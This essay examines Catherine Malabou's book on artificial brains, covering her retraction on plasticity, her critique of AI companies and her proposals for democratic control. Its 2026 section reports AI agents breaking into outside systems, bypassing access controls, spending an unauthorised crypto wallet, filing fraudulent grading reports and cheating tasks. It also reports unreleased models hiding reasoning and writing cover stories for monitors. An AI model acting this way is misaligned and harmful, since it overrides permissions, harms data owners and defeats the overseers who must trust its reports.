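# Catherine Malabou on who controls artificial brains

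## How did Malabou come to ask what to do with "their" artificial brain?

Catherine Malabou (born 1959) is a French philosopher best known for her work on plasticity, a concept she took from Hegel and applied to neuroscience. She says on her Kingston University page, *Ms Catherine Malabou*, that she wrote her doctorate under Jacques Derrida, taught at Paris-Nanterre, became a professor at Kingston in 2011, and in 2016 took up a one-semester chair at the University of California, Irvine, that Derrida had once held. In *Morphing Intelligence* (2019), her main book on artificial intelligence, she argues that the technology's danger comes from the people and companies that govern it, and that the remedy is shared, democratic control.

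Malabou gave three lectures at Irvine in May 2015 (p. xiii) and reworked them into a French book, which Presses Universitaires de France published in August 2017 as *Métamorphoses de l'intelligence*. Its subtitle was *Que faire de leur cerveau bleu ?*, or "What should we do with their blue brain?" Columbia University Press published Carolyn Shread's English translation in 2019 with a different subtitle, *From IQ Measurement to Artificial Brains*, and a new postscript, which Malabou dated April 2018 and which contains the main political argument. The earlier chapters largely record how she changed her mind about brains and computers, and the politics is hard to follow without knowing about that change.

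### The plastic brain as a resource for freedom

Malabou set out the view she later changed in *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, published in French in 2004 and in English in 2008. "Plasticity" comes from the Greek *plassein*, to mold, and she starts from two senses of the word (p. 5). Something plastic can receive form, as clay does, or give form, as the plastic arts and plastic surgery do. The brain does both in three ways. Connections between neurons take shape in the embryo and the child. Throughout life, experience strengthens or weakens the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Synapses in frequent use grow and transmit better, while neglected ones become less effective. After an injury, the brain can also reorganise. When a stroke destroys the region that moves the left arm, the patient may regain some movement by learning to use the motor cortex on the undamaged side (p. 28).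 Malabou adds a more violent sense from *plastique*, the explosive, in which what is plastic can also destroy its own form.

From here she builds a case about freedom. Genes fix the general layout of the brain but leave much of the detail to a person's history, so each of us partly makes the organ we think with. She says most people don't know this and confuse plasticity with flexibility, which employers praise when they want staff to accept temporary contracts and constant mobility. She calls flexibility "plasticity minus its genius" (p. 12). A flexible worker only takes the form the market imposes, whereas a plastic one can also give form, and so can refuse.

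This argument has a gap, which the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod comes close to pointing out in his foreword to the book. He observes that people in the Middle Ages had the same brain as people under modern capitalism, with the same capacity to learn, but society was organised differently. If so, we can't tell from plasticity alone when people will be free, since the stroke patient's cortex reorganises under any regime. At most, plasticity removes the excuse that biology has already settled how we must live.

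Malabou first used the computer as a contrast to the brain. Comparing the two had helped research from the 1950s to the 1980s, but she declared that the metaphor had "had its day" (p. 34), because a computer ran a central program while the brain had no center and left room for improvisation. She was more careful here than she later gave herself credit for, writing that plasticity discredits only the idea of a central controller, not mechanical explanation (p. 35). She also discussed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had described the computer as a machine with fixed wiring but "huge amounts of plasticity thanks to the memory" (p. 38). She took this seriously but said it was not important to determine whether such a machine existed, a question that became important thirteen years later.

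### The retraction

*Morphing Intelligence* divides the history of the concept of intelligence into three "metamorphoses" (pp. 14–16). In the first, intelligence is treated as inherited and measurable. Francis Galton studied hereditary genius, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built their 1905 scale to help struggling pupils, not to rank them, and later researchers looked for an intelligence gene. The second begins when biologists find that genes determine much less about intelligence than this search assumed. Brain development is largely epigenetic, meaning that habit, experience and education affect which connections form and last, and engineers start trying to simulate such a brain. In the third, which Malabou places in the future, intelligence is fully automatic and there is no longer a border between nature and artifice.

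She changes her mind at the end of the second. By page 81 she has an account of intelligence that rests on biology without being fatalistic, and she remarks that she could stop there. She continued because of an August 2014 news article about an IBM chip called TrueNorth.

TrueNorth came out of SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), a programme IBM launched with the US military in 2008. "Neuromorphic" means modelled on nerve cells. Malabou reports that the chip had 5.4 billion transistors, which provided the equivalent of 1 million programmable neurons and 256 million synapses, spread over 4,096 cores (p. 83). Conventional computers follow the von Neumann architecture, which separates memory from calculation, so data must travel between the two. Each TrueNorth core had its own memory, computation and communication. The cores worked in parallel, idle ones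 could stop to save energy, and the chip kept running if a few failed. IBM also showed a system of sixteen chips, with sixteen million neurons and four billion synapses.

Her reasoning from the chip to the retraction runs roughly like this:

1. TrueNorth joins computation and memory as nerve tissue does. The headline said that it mimics the brain, and Malabou objects that this is too weak: "It is a synapse" (p. 83).
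2. Processors of this type can adapt and transform themselves in response to their surroundings. So artificial intelligence has had its own epigenetic revolution, alongside the one in biology (p. 86).
3. It's tempting to answer that plasticity which somebody has programmed isn't real plasticity. But genes program the brain's plasticity too. Biological plasticity is "programmed not to be programmed" (p. 91).
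4. Plasticity therefore can't separate the brain from the machine, and the earlier book was "miles from the truth" (p. 90).

The third step is the best because it removes the easiest way to defend the old position and doesn't depend on any particular chip. The other steps rely on the hardware and on a film, Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system that adapts to him. Malabou says the film gave her the same shock as the chip did (p. 92).

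In chapter 3, Malabou writes, "I was indeed mistaken" (p. 113), and credits her change of mind to an essay by the historian David Bates. Ekin Erkan's 2020 review of *Morphing Intelligence* calls this a "profound admission" and also traces it partly to Bates. Bates cites the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who in the 1940s was already looking for a machine that could break down and then reorganise itself, as an injured nervous system sometimes does. He also cites Alan Turing, who held that a machine would show intelligence by departing from the strict discipline of computation. On this reading, the field's founders wanted plasticity in their machines from early on, and the image of the computer as a rigid rule-follower was always incomplete. Malabou could then treat automatism, a process that runs by itself, as something that can interrupt its own routine. She sets this against the philosopher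 Georges Canguilhem, who had held that a machine cannot fall ill and so cannot heal.

If Bates is right, it was a mistake to oppose plasticity to machines even before IBM built anything. But a plastic machine was still only a goal in 1943, and Malabou relied on TrueNorth as an example of an actual one.

### What the chip could do

A quotation Malabou uses on page 85 is a problem for her account of TrueNorth. Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, says: "We envision augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity." He is describing the next generation of computers, which would be able to learn while in use, as TrueNorth could not. Engineers trained a network on other machines and then loaded the finished connections onto the chip. The military programme had "plastic" in its name as a goal, which the chip had not reached.

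Malabou slips from the future tense to the present at this point. On page 86 she writes that the computers of tomorrow "will have" processors able to adapt and transform themselves, but by page 88 "adaptable, transformable, autonomous processors already exist," and nothing in between justifies the change.

TrueNorth's synapses aren't plastic by the standard Malabou had used in 2004. A synapse in the brain strengthens with use, but the chip's synapses stayed as the engineers had set them. The chip's tolerance of failed cores doesn't show plasticity either, at least not in the sense of reorganising after damage. It keeps running in the way a building with spare lifts does when one breaks.

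Ivan Bricka (2018) raises a related objection in his review *Catherine Malabou, Métamorphoses de l'intelligence*. He argues that software can learn and reprogram itself, but the hardware stays inert and does not interact with its environment. An organism's thinking develops from its whole body, whereas circuits merely implement a program. He would have liked Malabou to ask whether the data a computer receives resemble at all the surrounding world that an animal perceives and acts in.

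The hardware half of this objection no longer holds up well. Malabou's postscript already mentions memristors, electronic components that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst were building into brain-like processors (pp. 147–148). Past voltage and current physically change a memristor and so affect its resistance, which makes it much closer to a synapse than anything in TrueNorth. In September 2017, a month after the French edition appeared, Intel announced Loihi, a research chip that adjusts the strength of its synapses while it runs, following rules that users can program. By 2024 Intel had combined 1,152 chips of the next generation into a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. So the kind of chip that Malabou thought she was reading about in 2014 now exists. But NorthPole, the 2023 chip from Modha's own group, runs networks that have already been trained and does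 no learning itself.

Neuromorphic hardware is still a specialised field, though, and the leading machine learning systems of 2025 and 2026 are very large neural networks that run on more conventional processors. Training adjusts a network's billions of internal weights against examples and feedback until it performs well, so nobody writes out the rules it follows. Afterwards it can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples within a single conversation, and it can write and repair software over long stretches of work. If plasticity means receiving form and giving it, these systems arguably do both, and they support Malabou's retraction better than the chip she based it on.

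AI models lack the continuous plasticity of the brain. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so what it picks up in a conversation doesn't last unless the developer trains it again. Continuous training doesn't solve this. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they must learn one task after another for a long time. In one experiment with a long series of image-sorting tasks, accuracy fell to about the level of a far simpler linear network. The researchers call this lost ability "plasticity". To preserve it, they had to design a method that continually resets a small share of the least-used units.

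So the retraction partly holds. Machines can be plastic to some degree, and anyone who wants to reserve a free domain for humans will have to base it on something other than plasticity. But Malabou's stronger statements do not follow. She writes of a "structural identity" between brain and computer (p. 113) and of glimpsing a "perfect simulation of the human brain" (p. 114), and neither TrueNorth nor the networks of 2026 support either claim. She had pulled back from these claims herself by April 2018. In the postscript she says that the closer the imitation, the more it reveals a difference in nature between the two kinds of brain (p. 150), though she gives as her reason the processing power of algorithms, not the way they learn.

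The retraction may not have needed to reach so far into the earlier book's politics. Malabou says that the difference between "biological plasticity and technological flexibility" was central to that book and turned out not to exist (p. 92). But in 2004 flexibility was mainly something that managers demanded of workers, and what a chip can do has no bearing on whether workers should accept that demand. Chapter 3 opens with a more damaging objection. Malabou imagines the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu scolding her for naivety, because power of every kind can capture a brain that experience shapes. Her example is the head of the French television channel TF1, who in 2004 described what he sold to advertisers as "human-brain free time" (p. 98). On that view, plasticity never guaranteed freedom, in humans or in anything else.

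### From "our" brain to "their" brain

Malabou ends Chapter 2 by rewriting the old title as "what should we do with their blue brain?" (p. 95). The important word is "their". "Blue brain" refers to the Blue Brain Project, an attempt in Lausanne to simulate a brain on an IBM supercomputer.

In 2004, "our brain" meant the one in each reader's head. Malabou called what to do with it a question for everyone (p. 11), and nobody needed permission to ask it, since they already had a brain. They still had to become conscious of it and use it, which made the question one about freedom. But other people design an artificial brain, pay for it and decide what it is for, so the rest of us can ask what to do with it only by claiming a say over something we don't own.

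The evidence on machine learning supports this shift better than Malabou's own argument, which was that the two kinds of plasticity are the same. The difference between them is a stronger reason for it. A brain changes through the life of the person who has it, whereas machine plasticity is currently largely under an operator's control. The developer of a commercial model decides when its training starts and stops, what goes into it, and which version the public gets.

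Malabou concludes that intelligence "is not ours, and it's not theirs either" (p. 139), because it has no fixed being that anyone could own. That may be true of intelligence as such, but chips, data and laboratories have owners. Apart from a passing reference to "computer lobbies" (p. 127), she says little in the 2017 chapters about who those owners are or what they want. She turns to the companies and their founders only in the postscript.

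## Who holds power over artificial intelligence, and is that the real danger?

Malabou had a theory of power before she had companies to apply it to. She presents it in chapter 3, where she imagines Bourdieu scolding her and telling her that brain dispositions "are readily captured by power—be it state, economic, or cybernetic" (p. 97).

The capture works through habit. Bourdieu took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal the idea that people are partly automata, and that the mind comes to accept what the body does often enough. School, which Malabou discusses later (pp. 110–111), illustrates this. After years of doing the same things at the same time, children sit still and wait their turn without being told. They also pick up the categories the school sorts them by, so a child who did badly may see her rank as a fact about herself and conclude that she isn't clever. Bourdieu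 concludes that a state doesn't necessarily need orders or force if it can produce habits of thought that match the existing order (p. 98).

Brain plasticity allows repetition to form habits, whether the repetition serves the person or the employer. Malabou concedes this, calling plasticity "an ideological norm" as much as a resource (p. 98). She thinks it pointless to worry about machines competing with brains unless we first recognize that societies were producing automatons long before computers (p. 99). This is the earliest form of her claim that the danger of AI comes from humans.

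### An artificial brain with a director

The "blue brain" of the French subtitle refers to the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 and directed with public funding. He began by simulating the neocortical column of a rat, a tiny cylinder of about 10,000 neurons. In 2013 he launched the much larger Human Brain Project, mostly with European Union money. Malabou reports a first artificial column in 2008, a circuit of a hundred columns in 2011, and a simulated human brain of 100 billion cells due in 2023 (p. 94). Markram also hoped to make the simulated human brain conscious.

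Taxpayers funded most of this. The Swiss government paid about 20 million francs a year for Blue Brain from 2011, according to Technology Networks' *Simulating the Brain*. The Human Brain Project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, according to Scientific American's August 2023 history of the project, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

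Malabou says that nearly 800 neuroscientists criticised the cost, centralisation and unconvincing results of Blue Brain in an open letter of 7 July 2014 (p. 94), but she has confused it with another project. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) is about the European project, and it calls the project's goal noble but its course divisive. Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee had cut a large part of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories had left as a result. More than 150 scientists signed the letter at first, and the list kept growing. The letter had some effect. The EU appointed independent specialists to examine the project, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee and replace it with a larger body.

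Neither project simulated a human brain. The European project stopped funding research in September 2023. It had produced detailed maps of some 200 brain regions and useful tools for epilepsy surgery, but Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who was part of it, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* presents a later expert review as much more favorable, but EBRAINS is the project's successor. The Blue Brain Project ran until the end of 2024, and by then its stated aim was to simulate a mouse brain. It published its code and data, and an independent nonprofit foundation took over in 2025.

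So Malabou's question was about one of the more accountable artificial brains. It was still "theirs" in the sense that other neuroscientists and officials forced the change of leadership, and nobody asked the wider public. But it is a poor model for the power she goes on to attack, because critics of a company that funds its own research have no equivalent of the Commission to write to.

### The case against the founders

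In the postscript, Malabou says that the danger "lies not with machines but with humans" (p. 151). She calls people who build AI while predicting disaster from it "pyromaniac firefighters" (p. 152).

Her main example is Elon Musk. *Recursive Power*, a study of how people talk about governing AI, recounts that in 2014 he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", while investing in AI firms because, he said, he wanted to keep the risks under control. Malabou's account starts in December 2015, when Musk announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would benefit humanity. The next year he founded Neuralink, which aims to connect brains to electronic circuits. Malabou asks, "How is this strategy not contradictory?" (p. 152).

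Someone who believes that others will build a dangerous technology anyway may sincerely decide that it's better to get there first and take more care. OpenAI's founders reasoned roughly this way, and so did the founders of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, when they left OpenAI. Malabou can fairly say that this reasoning is very convenient for those who use it. Musk has since made her case easier to argue. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and also incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

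A nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI, but its board lost the one time it tried to overrule the chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. (The neuroscientists' letter had about as many signatures and helped to remove a director.) In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the right to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27 percent.

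Malabou is more respectful of Mark Zuckerberg. She calls his 2017 essay "Building Global Community" a "fine text" and suggests it may be the first political message sent to two billion people over a digital platform (p. 156). In it, Zuckerberg proposes that Facebook use AI to help build a "global safety infrastructure" against terrorism, disease and climate change. Malabou objects to his use of "we", which sometimes seems to mean humanity but in practice means Facebook's owners, who address the users as "you". She says that Facebook alone decides what is good for the community and that its publication rules "are not up for debate" (p. 157). She also cites the then-recent Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of users.

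Facebook had once put its rules to a vote. From 2009, users could overrule a policy change if 30 percent of them took part. In December 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish these votes, and nearly nine out of ten voters opposed the proposal. Fewer than one percent of users had voted, so Facebook went ahead. The episode supports Malabou's reading of "we", since the company set the threshold and could abolish the votes. The low turnout also counts against the expectation that users will take up a share of power as soon as someone offers it.

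Malabou's complaint about Google concerns openness. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, said in 2017 that AI research belonged in "open labs", and Google had already released TensorFlow, its software library for building and training neural networks. Malabou follows Frédéric Charles, a digital strategist, in asking who benefits (p. 158). The library isn't much use for competing with Google without the company's data, computers and specialists, and the specialists keep their secrets. Malabou describes this as making intelligence available while "confiscating it".

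Malabou understates how much AI research has spread beyond the companies that produced it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But the power went to another company, which then became more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how it was trained. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and the second is the kind of reason Malabou had taught her readers to distrust.

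This theory of power differs from the one in chapter 3. In Bourdieu's version, power lies in everyone's habits and works even if all the directors are sincere. Malabou leaves Bourdieu out of the postscript and treats power as something that a few men hold and could in principle give up. She doesn't say how the two theories fit together. If Bourdieu is right, better-behaved founders would still leave two billion people with the habits that Facebook has trained.

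### Where the state went

The postscript treats states mainly as regulators (pp. 158–161). This is odd, because "state" is the first item on Bourdieu's list, and the chip that changed Malabou's mind came from a programme with the US military. Governments were already involved in AI in 2018. Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* (2020) lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China among those that had drafted national AI plans, and quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in the field "will rule the world". The postscript doesn't mention China.

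The only reference to armies in Malabou's text comes from Schmidt, who told his audience that AI research should not take place in military laboratories (p. 157). He was chairing a Pentagon advisory board at the time. In April 2018, the date Malabou gives for her text, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Malabou criticises the companies' public statements but overlooks the military, one of their most important customers.

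### Why she dismisses the machine takeover

Malabou distinguishes two ways of losing control of AI (p. 153). One is the voluntary letting go that she recommends. In the other, machines "disconnect" themselves from human control and defeat us, which she calls "a science-fiction scenario that makes no sense if one thinks about it". She doesn't do much of the thinking on the page, so her reasons have to come from the surrounding argument. There seem to be three:

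- The people who promote the scenario are in control and want to stay there. Fear of the machine draws attention away from its owner.
- The scenario assumes that artificial brains resemble ours and will therefore compete with us. Malabou thinks that the resemblance turns into a difference in nature (pp. 149–150, 154–155).
- Machines have no drive to dominate. They carry out the impulses of their owners and are "the instruments of these impulses—not the instigators" (p. 154).

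None of these arguments fully supports her conclusion. The first may explain why an executive repeats a warning, but it can't show that the warning is false. Malabou herself credits the physicist Stephen Hawking with giving the first warning (p. 146), and he had no AI company to protect. A machine can also do harm without resembling or envying us, by pursuing a task in a way that nobody allowed. The less it resembles us, the harder that may be to foresee.

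The third reason conflicts with Malabou's own account of how the machines work. A few pages earlier she says that recurrent neural networks are not preprogrammed and "produce their own rules" (p. 148), and she takes this as a sign of real intelligence. If she is right, the owner's wishes don't determine what the machine does.

### What the agents did in 2026

By 2026 there was evidence relevant to the argument. Companies now run AI models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a page for reporting such cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't learn of most of them until months later.

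In one case, an internal model requested data from a government website and was refused. It then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. The question of whether this was "ethical" appeared several times in its written reasoning, but it carried on. In another case, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned", and it made a payment with them. OpenAI discovered this about three months later. On 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

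Outsiders were affected too. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor.

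This makes it hard to go on saying that loss of control makes no sense, although it isn't the takeover that Malabou had in mind. No machine has conquered anybody, and OpenAI can still retrain or switch off the models concerned. But even if the agents were its instruments, they went about its tasks in ways it had neither authorised nor wanted, and the people supposedly in control often didn't know what was happening.

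Malabou could reasonably reply that people created the conditions for all of this, including the agents' tasks and the graders used to train them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes reports in which the companies put much of the blame on small operating mistakes that left agents with access to the internet, and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that automated graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made more of it likely.

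That makes the companies responsible, but it doesn't mean they were in control, and the argument depends on both. The Australian response separates the two. A government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for cases where a model "engages in harmful conduct" and its developer failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Such a law would blame the company, as Malabou would, but it only makes sense if the model can do harm the company didn't intend.

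### Two claims, not one

Malabou tends to conflate the claim that a few people hold too much power over AI with the claim that the machines pose no danger of their own. The first doesn't entail the second, because a handful of companies could own every advanced model and still be unable to predict what the models do. Spreading ownership wouldn't make a model safe either. A public laboratory that trained its agents with the same faulty graders could expect the same cheating.

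Her first claim holds up well, though the companies have changed. She worried about GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), whereas two of the most powerful AI developers of 2026 are Anthropic, which did not exist when she wrote, and OpenAI, which she knew as Musk's nonprofit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Power over AI isn't completely concentrated, because other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published the weights of large models for anyone with enough hardware to run. It is most concentrated at the frontier, where the public can't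 see which models exist.

The same report says that the unreleased models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers are therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good. Malabou's suspicion seems shrewd here, because fear of the machines would become a reason to leave the strongest ones with the people who already have them. But her suspicion doesn't fit everyone who is afraid. Employees told Mills that they expected executives to choose profit over safety, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new models altogether, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep control. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

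Concentrated power also makes the machines' misbehaviour harder to deal with, because outsiders depend on the companies to tell them about it. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki from mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The company knew for weeks and said nothing, on the grounds that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The public found out because researchers pieced together the agents' activity and published it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

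## What would democratic control of artificial intelligence look like?

If outsiders know only what an AI company chooses to publish, they can't have much say over what it does. Malabou wants everyone to have a say. She gives her reasons in chapter 3 of *Morphing Intelligence* and her proposals in the postscript.

### From habit to democracy

Malabou starts from an ambiguity in the word "automatism" (p. 100). It usually means an involuntary movement, like a knee jerk. But the Greek *automatos* means "that which moves by itself", so the word can also describe something spontaneous. Malabou thinks intelligence is automatic in both senses and that people can use the second against the first.

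She gets the details from John Dewey (1859–1952), the American philosopher and educational reformer, who saw intelligence as a way of solving practical problems. Suppose a town has always dealt with traffic jams by widening its roads. This once worked, and the engineers now do it without thinking, but lately the jams return within a year. An inquiry, in Dewey's sense, has five steps (p. 102). People sense a difficulty, work out what it is, think of a possible solution, reason through its consequences, and test it by observation and experiment. The town may decide that it needs buses. Running buses will become a habit too, and will eventually need revising. Malabou says that intelligence is itself "the habit of solving problems" (p. 104), but that it differs from other habits because it can change them.

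Intelligence becomes social because people have different points of view. We see a problem through our past experience, so a driver and someone who can't afford a car will describe the town's traffic differently. To define the problem well, people have to look at it from several sides and see their own behaviour as others see it. Malabou concludes that intelligence is collective by nature (p. 109). She credits Dewey with this whole argument, but her own endnote shows that the passage she quotes about seeing oneself as others do is by his friend George Herbert Mead.

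Experimental democracy applies the same method to politics. People share what they know about a common problem, try a solution and revise it. Dewey held that ideas nobody communicates are only "soliloquy" (p. 110). He wanted schools to work as cooperative communities so children would get used to thinking together.

A company can collect the views of millions of users and still decide alone, so gathering many points of view doesn't make a decision democratic. In a passage of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that chapter 3 leaves out, Dewey wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He added that experts who don't hear from the public end up governing for the few. Experts who can safely ignore complaints have little reason to listen, which is a reason to give people some power as well as ask for their views.

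### What networks add

Malabou quotes Dewey's view that public opinion becomes real only when ideas pass by word of mouth in a local community (p. 110). She later writes that experimental democracy now takes the form of a virtual community (p. 126). Here she draws on the philosopher Pierre Lévy, whose *Cyberculture* came out in French in 1997. Lévy argued that computing should aim less at making machines intelligent than at pooling people's skill, imagination and energy, which he called collective intelligence. He expected the network connecting people to have no centre.

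A few companies have since become its centres. Malabou warns that "computer lobbies" can replace users' autonomy with uniform behaviour (p. 127). She also quotes Jacques Rancière, a French philosopher who writes about equality. He says that the collective intelligence a system of domination produces is "only ever the intelligence of that system" (p. 128). If he is right, connecting two billion people won't make them equal when somebody else has set the terms.

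Her example is the massive open online course, or MOOC (pp. 122–123). A student with a job and children can combine courses from several countries, so MOOCs should be a powerful case of experimental democracy. In practice, Malabou says, star professors lend their names to the courses, often for less than they earn in a classroom, and universities may rely even more on insecure temporary teachers. She also wonders whether American universities designed MOOCs for students too poor to attend elite institutions.

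The evidence suggests a different inequality. John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 Harvard and MIT courses for *Science* in 2015 and found that American participants tended to live in richer neighbourhoods than average. Teenagers were more likely to earn a certificate if they had a college-educated parent. In 2021 the two universities sold edX, the nonprofit platform they had founded for these courses, to a company for $800 million. The millions of students who had used the platform had no vote on the sale.

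### If nobody owns intelligence

Malabou's claim that intelligence "is not ours, and it's not theirs either" (p. 139) doesn't settle who may own a data centre, or who should decide what a company trains its models to do. People can own calculators and refuse to lend them even though nobody owns arithmetic. She needs a political premise to answer such questions.

She supplies two in the postscript, though she doesn't present them as premises:

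- Shared decisions are better decisions. She calls communal decision-making the only "dispassionate, rational, responsible" way to respond to AI (p. 154).
- Nobody should dominate everyone else. She says that a global community with shared responsibility is the only alternative to the rule of "new emperors" (p. 153).

Democratic control could aim at better decisions or at preventing domination, and these aims lead to different institutions. A company might make better decisions by consulting widely, but to prevent domination, people must be able to stop the company. Neither aim depends on whether anyone can own intelligence, so Malabou could drop her claim about ownership on page 139 without weakening her politics.

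She also quotes a remark from Dewey that could have given her a third premise, though she doesn't use it that way. He says that tools embody the knowledge of the past, so people who could never have invented them can use them intelligently (p. 109). This fits language models well, because they learn from text that millions of people wrote, and one could argue that those people have a claim on the models. But that would be a claim to part-ownership, which is nearly the opposite of saying that nobody owns them.

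Malabou's proposals would change who makes decisions about chips and models without requiring public ownership of either. They resemble existing laws that limit what factory owners may release into a river.

### Did she trust the promises too easily?

Reviewers of the French edition had no programme to discuss. Bricka noted that the book ends with intelligence caught between coercion and emancipation, and that Malabou "goes no further". In *L'intelligence, toujours artificielle*, published three months before the date on the postscript, the sociologist Tristan Fournier (2018) was more critical. He took the word "their" in the subtitle as a sign that Malabou was distancing herself from the political issues. He also complained that she sometimes seemed to accept too easily what AI's promoters promise, such as understanding Alzheimer's disease and freeing people from housework. Fournier thought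 that a neoliberal logic of performance lay behind these promises, and that they raised political problems such as the medicalisation of daily life and the privacy of personal data.

This is a little unfair to chapter 3, which discusses computer lobbies and underpaid professors. But Malabou herself says in the postscript that she had not yet acknowledged the danger clearly enough (p. 146). She doesn't mention Fournier there, but she answers part of his charge by criticising the companies by name and citing the Cambridge Analytica affair, which was about personal data. She doesn't discuss medicine. She still calls AI "first and foremost an indicator of progress" and considers this obvious (p. 154), and Fournier is still right that she doesn't ask whether the benefits will arrive or who will get them.

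### Letting go

The postscript's central proposal is "a concerted, voluntary renunciation of the individualistic and competitive form of power" (p. 153). Malabou is mainly addressing the companies, and she asks which of them would really exchange hierarchy, competition and secrets for "horizontal" governance, in which equals decide together. It matters that the renunciation is concerted, because a company that gave up power alone would probably hand it to its rivals.

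Malabou wants to replace company rule with a "participatory democracy of intelligence" that gives every citizen a central role in decisions (p. 158). International law would provide the framework, so that this democracy wouldn't depend entirely on private initiative. Regulators would systematically consult "cybercitizens" about whether current tax and welfare systems can last, about new models of employment and about a universal income (p. 161). Online networks of mutual assistance would become bodies that make real decisions (p. 162). She later develops the idea of mutual assistance through the anarchist Peter Kropotkin.

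It's unclear how much power this gives the public, because consulting people is much weaker than letting them decide. Erkan reads Malabou as calling for the public to vote on legislation about algorithms, which is clearer than what she proposed. She doesn't say who would choose the questions or what would happen to a company that ignored the answers. The voluntary part of her proposal is also hard to reconcile with the legal part, because if companies won't let go, a government will have to force them, and that isn't letting go in her sense.

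Malabou expects critics to call the idea a double bind, like "let's decide not to decide" (p. 161). She replies that only a new mindset can break such loops. This is a weak answer, since the critics will want to know where the new mindset comes from. Her own definition of letting go allows a better one. Someone who joins a jury stops deciding alone and decides with eleven other people, which isn't paradoxical.

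But Malabou wants more than a jury. She also writes that there is "no future without a loss of control", and that the wish to program how self-directing machines develop "shuts down the future" (p. 162). By "control" she here means control over the machines, whereas before she meant the power of some people over others. Even if people share power over AI, they may well want to control it tightly.

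### The fourth blow

The new mindset involves accepting an injury. Sigmund Freud said that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the ego isn't master in its own house. Malabou adds AI as the fourth, because a simulation of intelligence now exceeds the original (pp. 162–164). The historian Bruce Mazlish made a similar argument in 1967, saying that people would have to give up the idea that a sharp break separates them from machines. The comparison is easier to accept now than in 2018, since AI has become much more capable.

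Malabou believes that we can recover only if we accept the loss and learn to be "creative otherwise" (p. 151). She gives no example, and Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, who reviewed the book for The Wire, found it unclear what this means.

Malabou thinks transhumanists refuse to accept the blow. They hope to use prostheses to raise human abilities to the level of machines, which she calls "hypernarcissism" and considers impossible by definition (p. 162). She wants a political transformation instead, a change in how people relate to one another. Her objection works only against the hope of equalling machines. A person can benefit from an implant without matching a computer, as paralysed patients do when they use implants to move a cursor.

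The comparison with Freud also fails on the point that matters most to Malabou's politics, because nobody owned the Copernican system, whereas a few companies control AI. People could accept that machines outdo them and still leave those companies in charge.

### From a resolution to a law with fines

Malabou's one detailed legal example is the European Parliament's resolution on robotics of 16 February 2017 (pp. 159–161). She says that a "Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics" submitted the report behind it, but no such body existed. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wrote the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), addressing its recommendations to the European Commission. The mistake hides how weak the resolution was. The Parliament was only asking the Commission to propose a law, which the Commission normally has to do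 before the Parliament can pass one.

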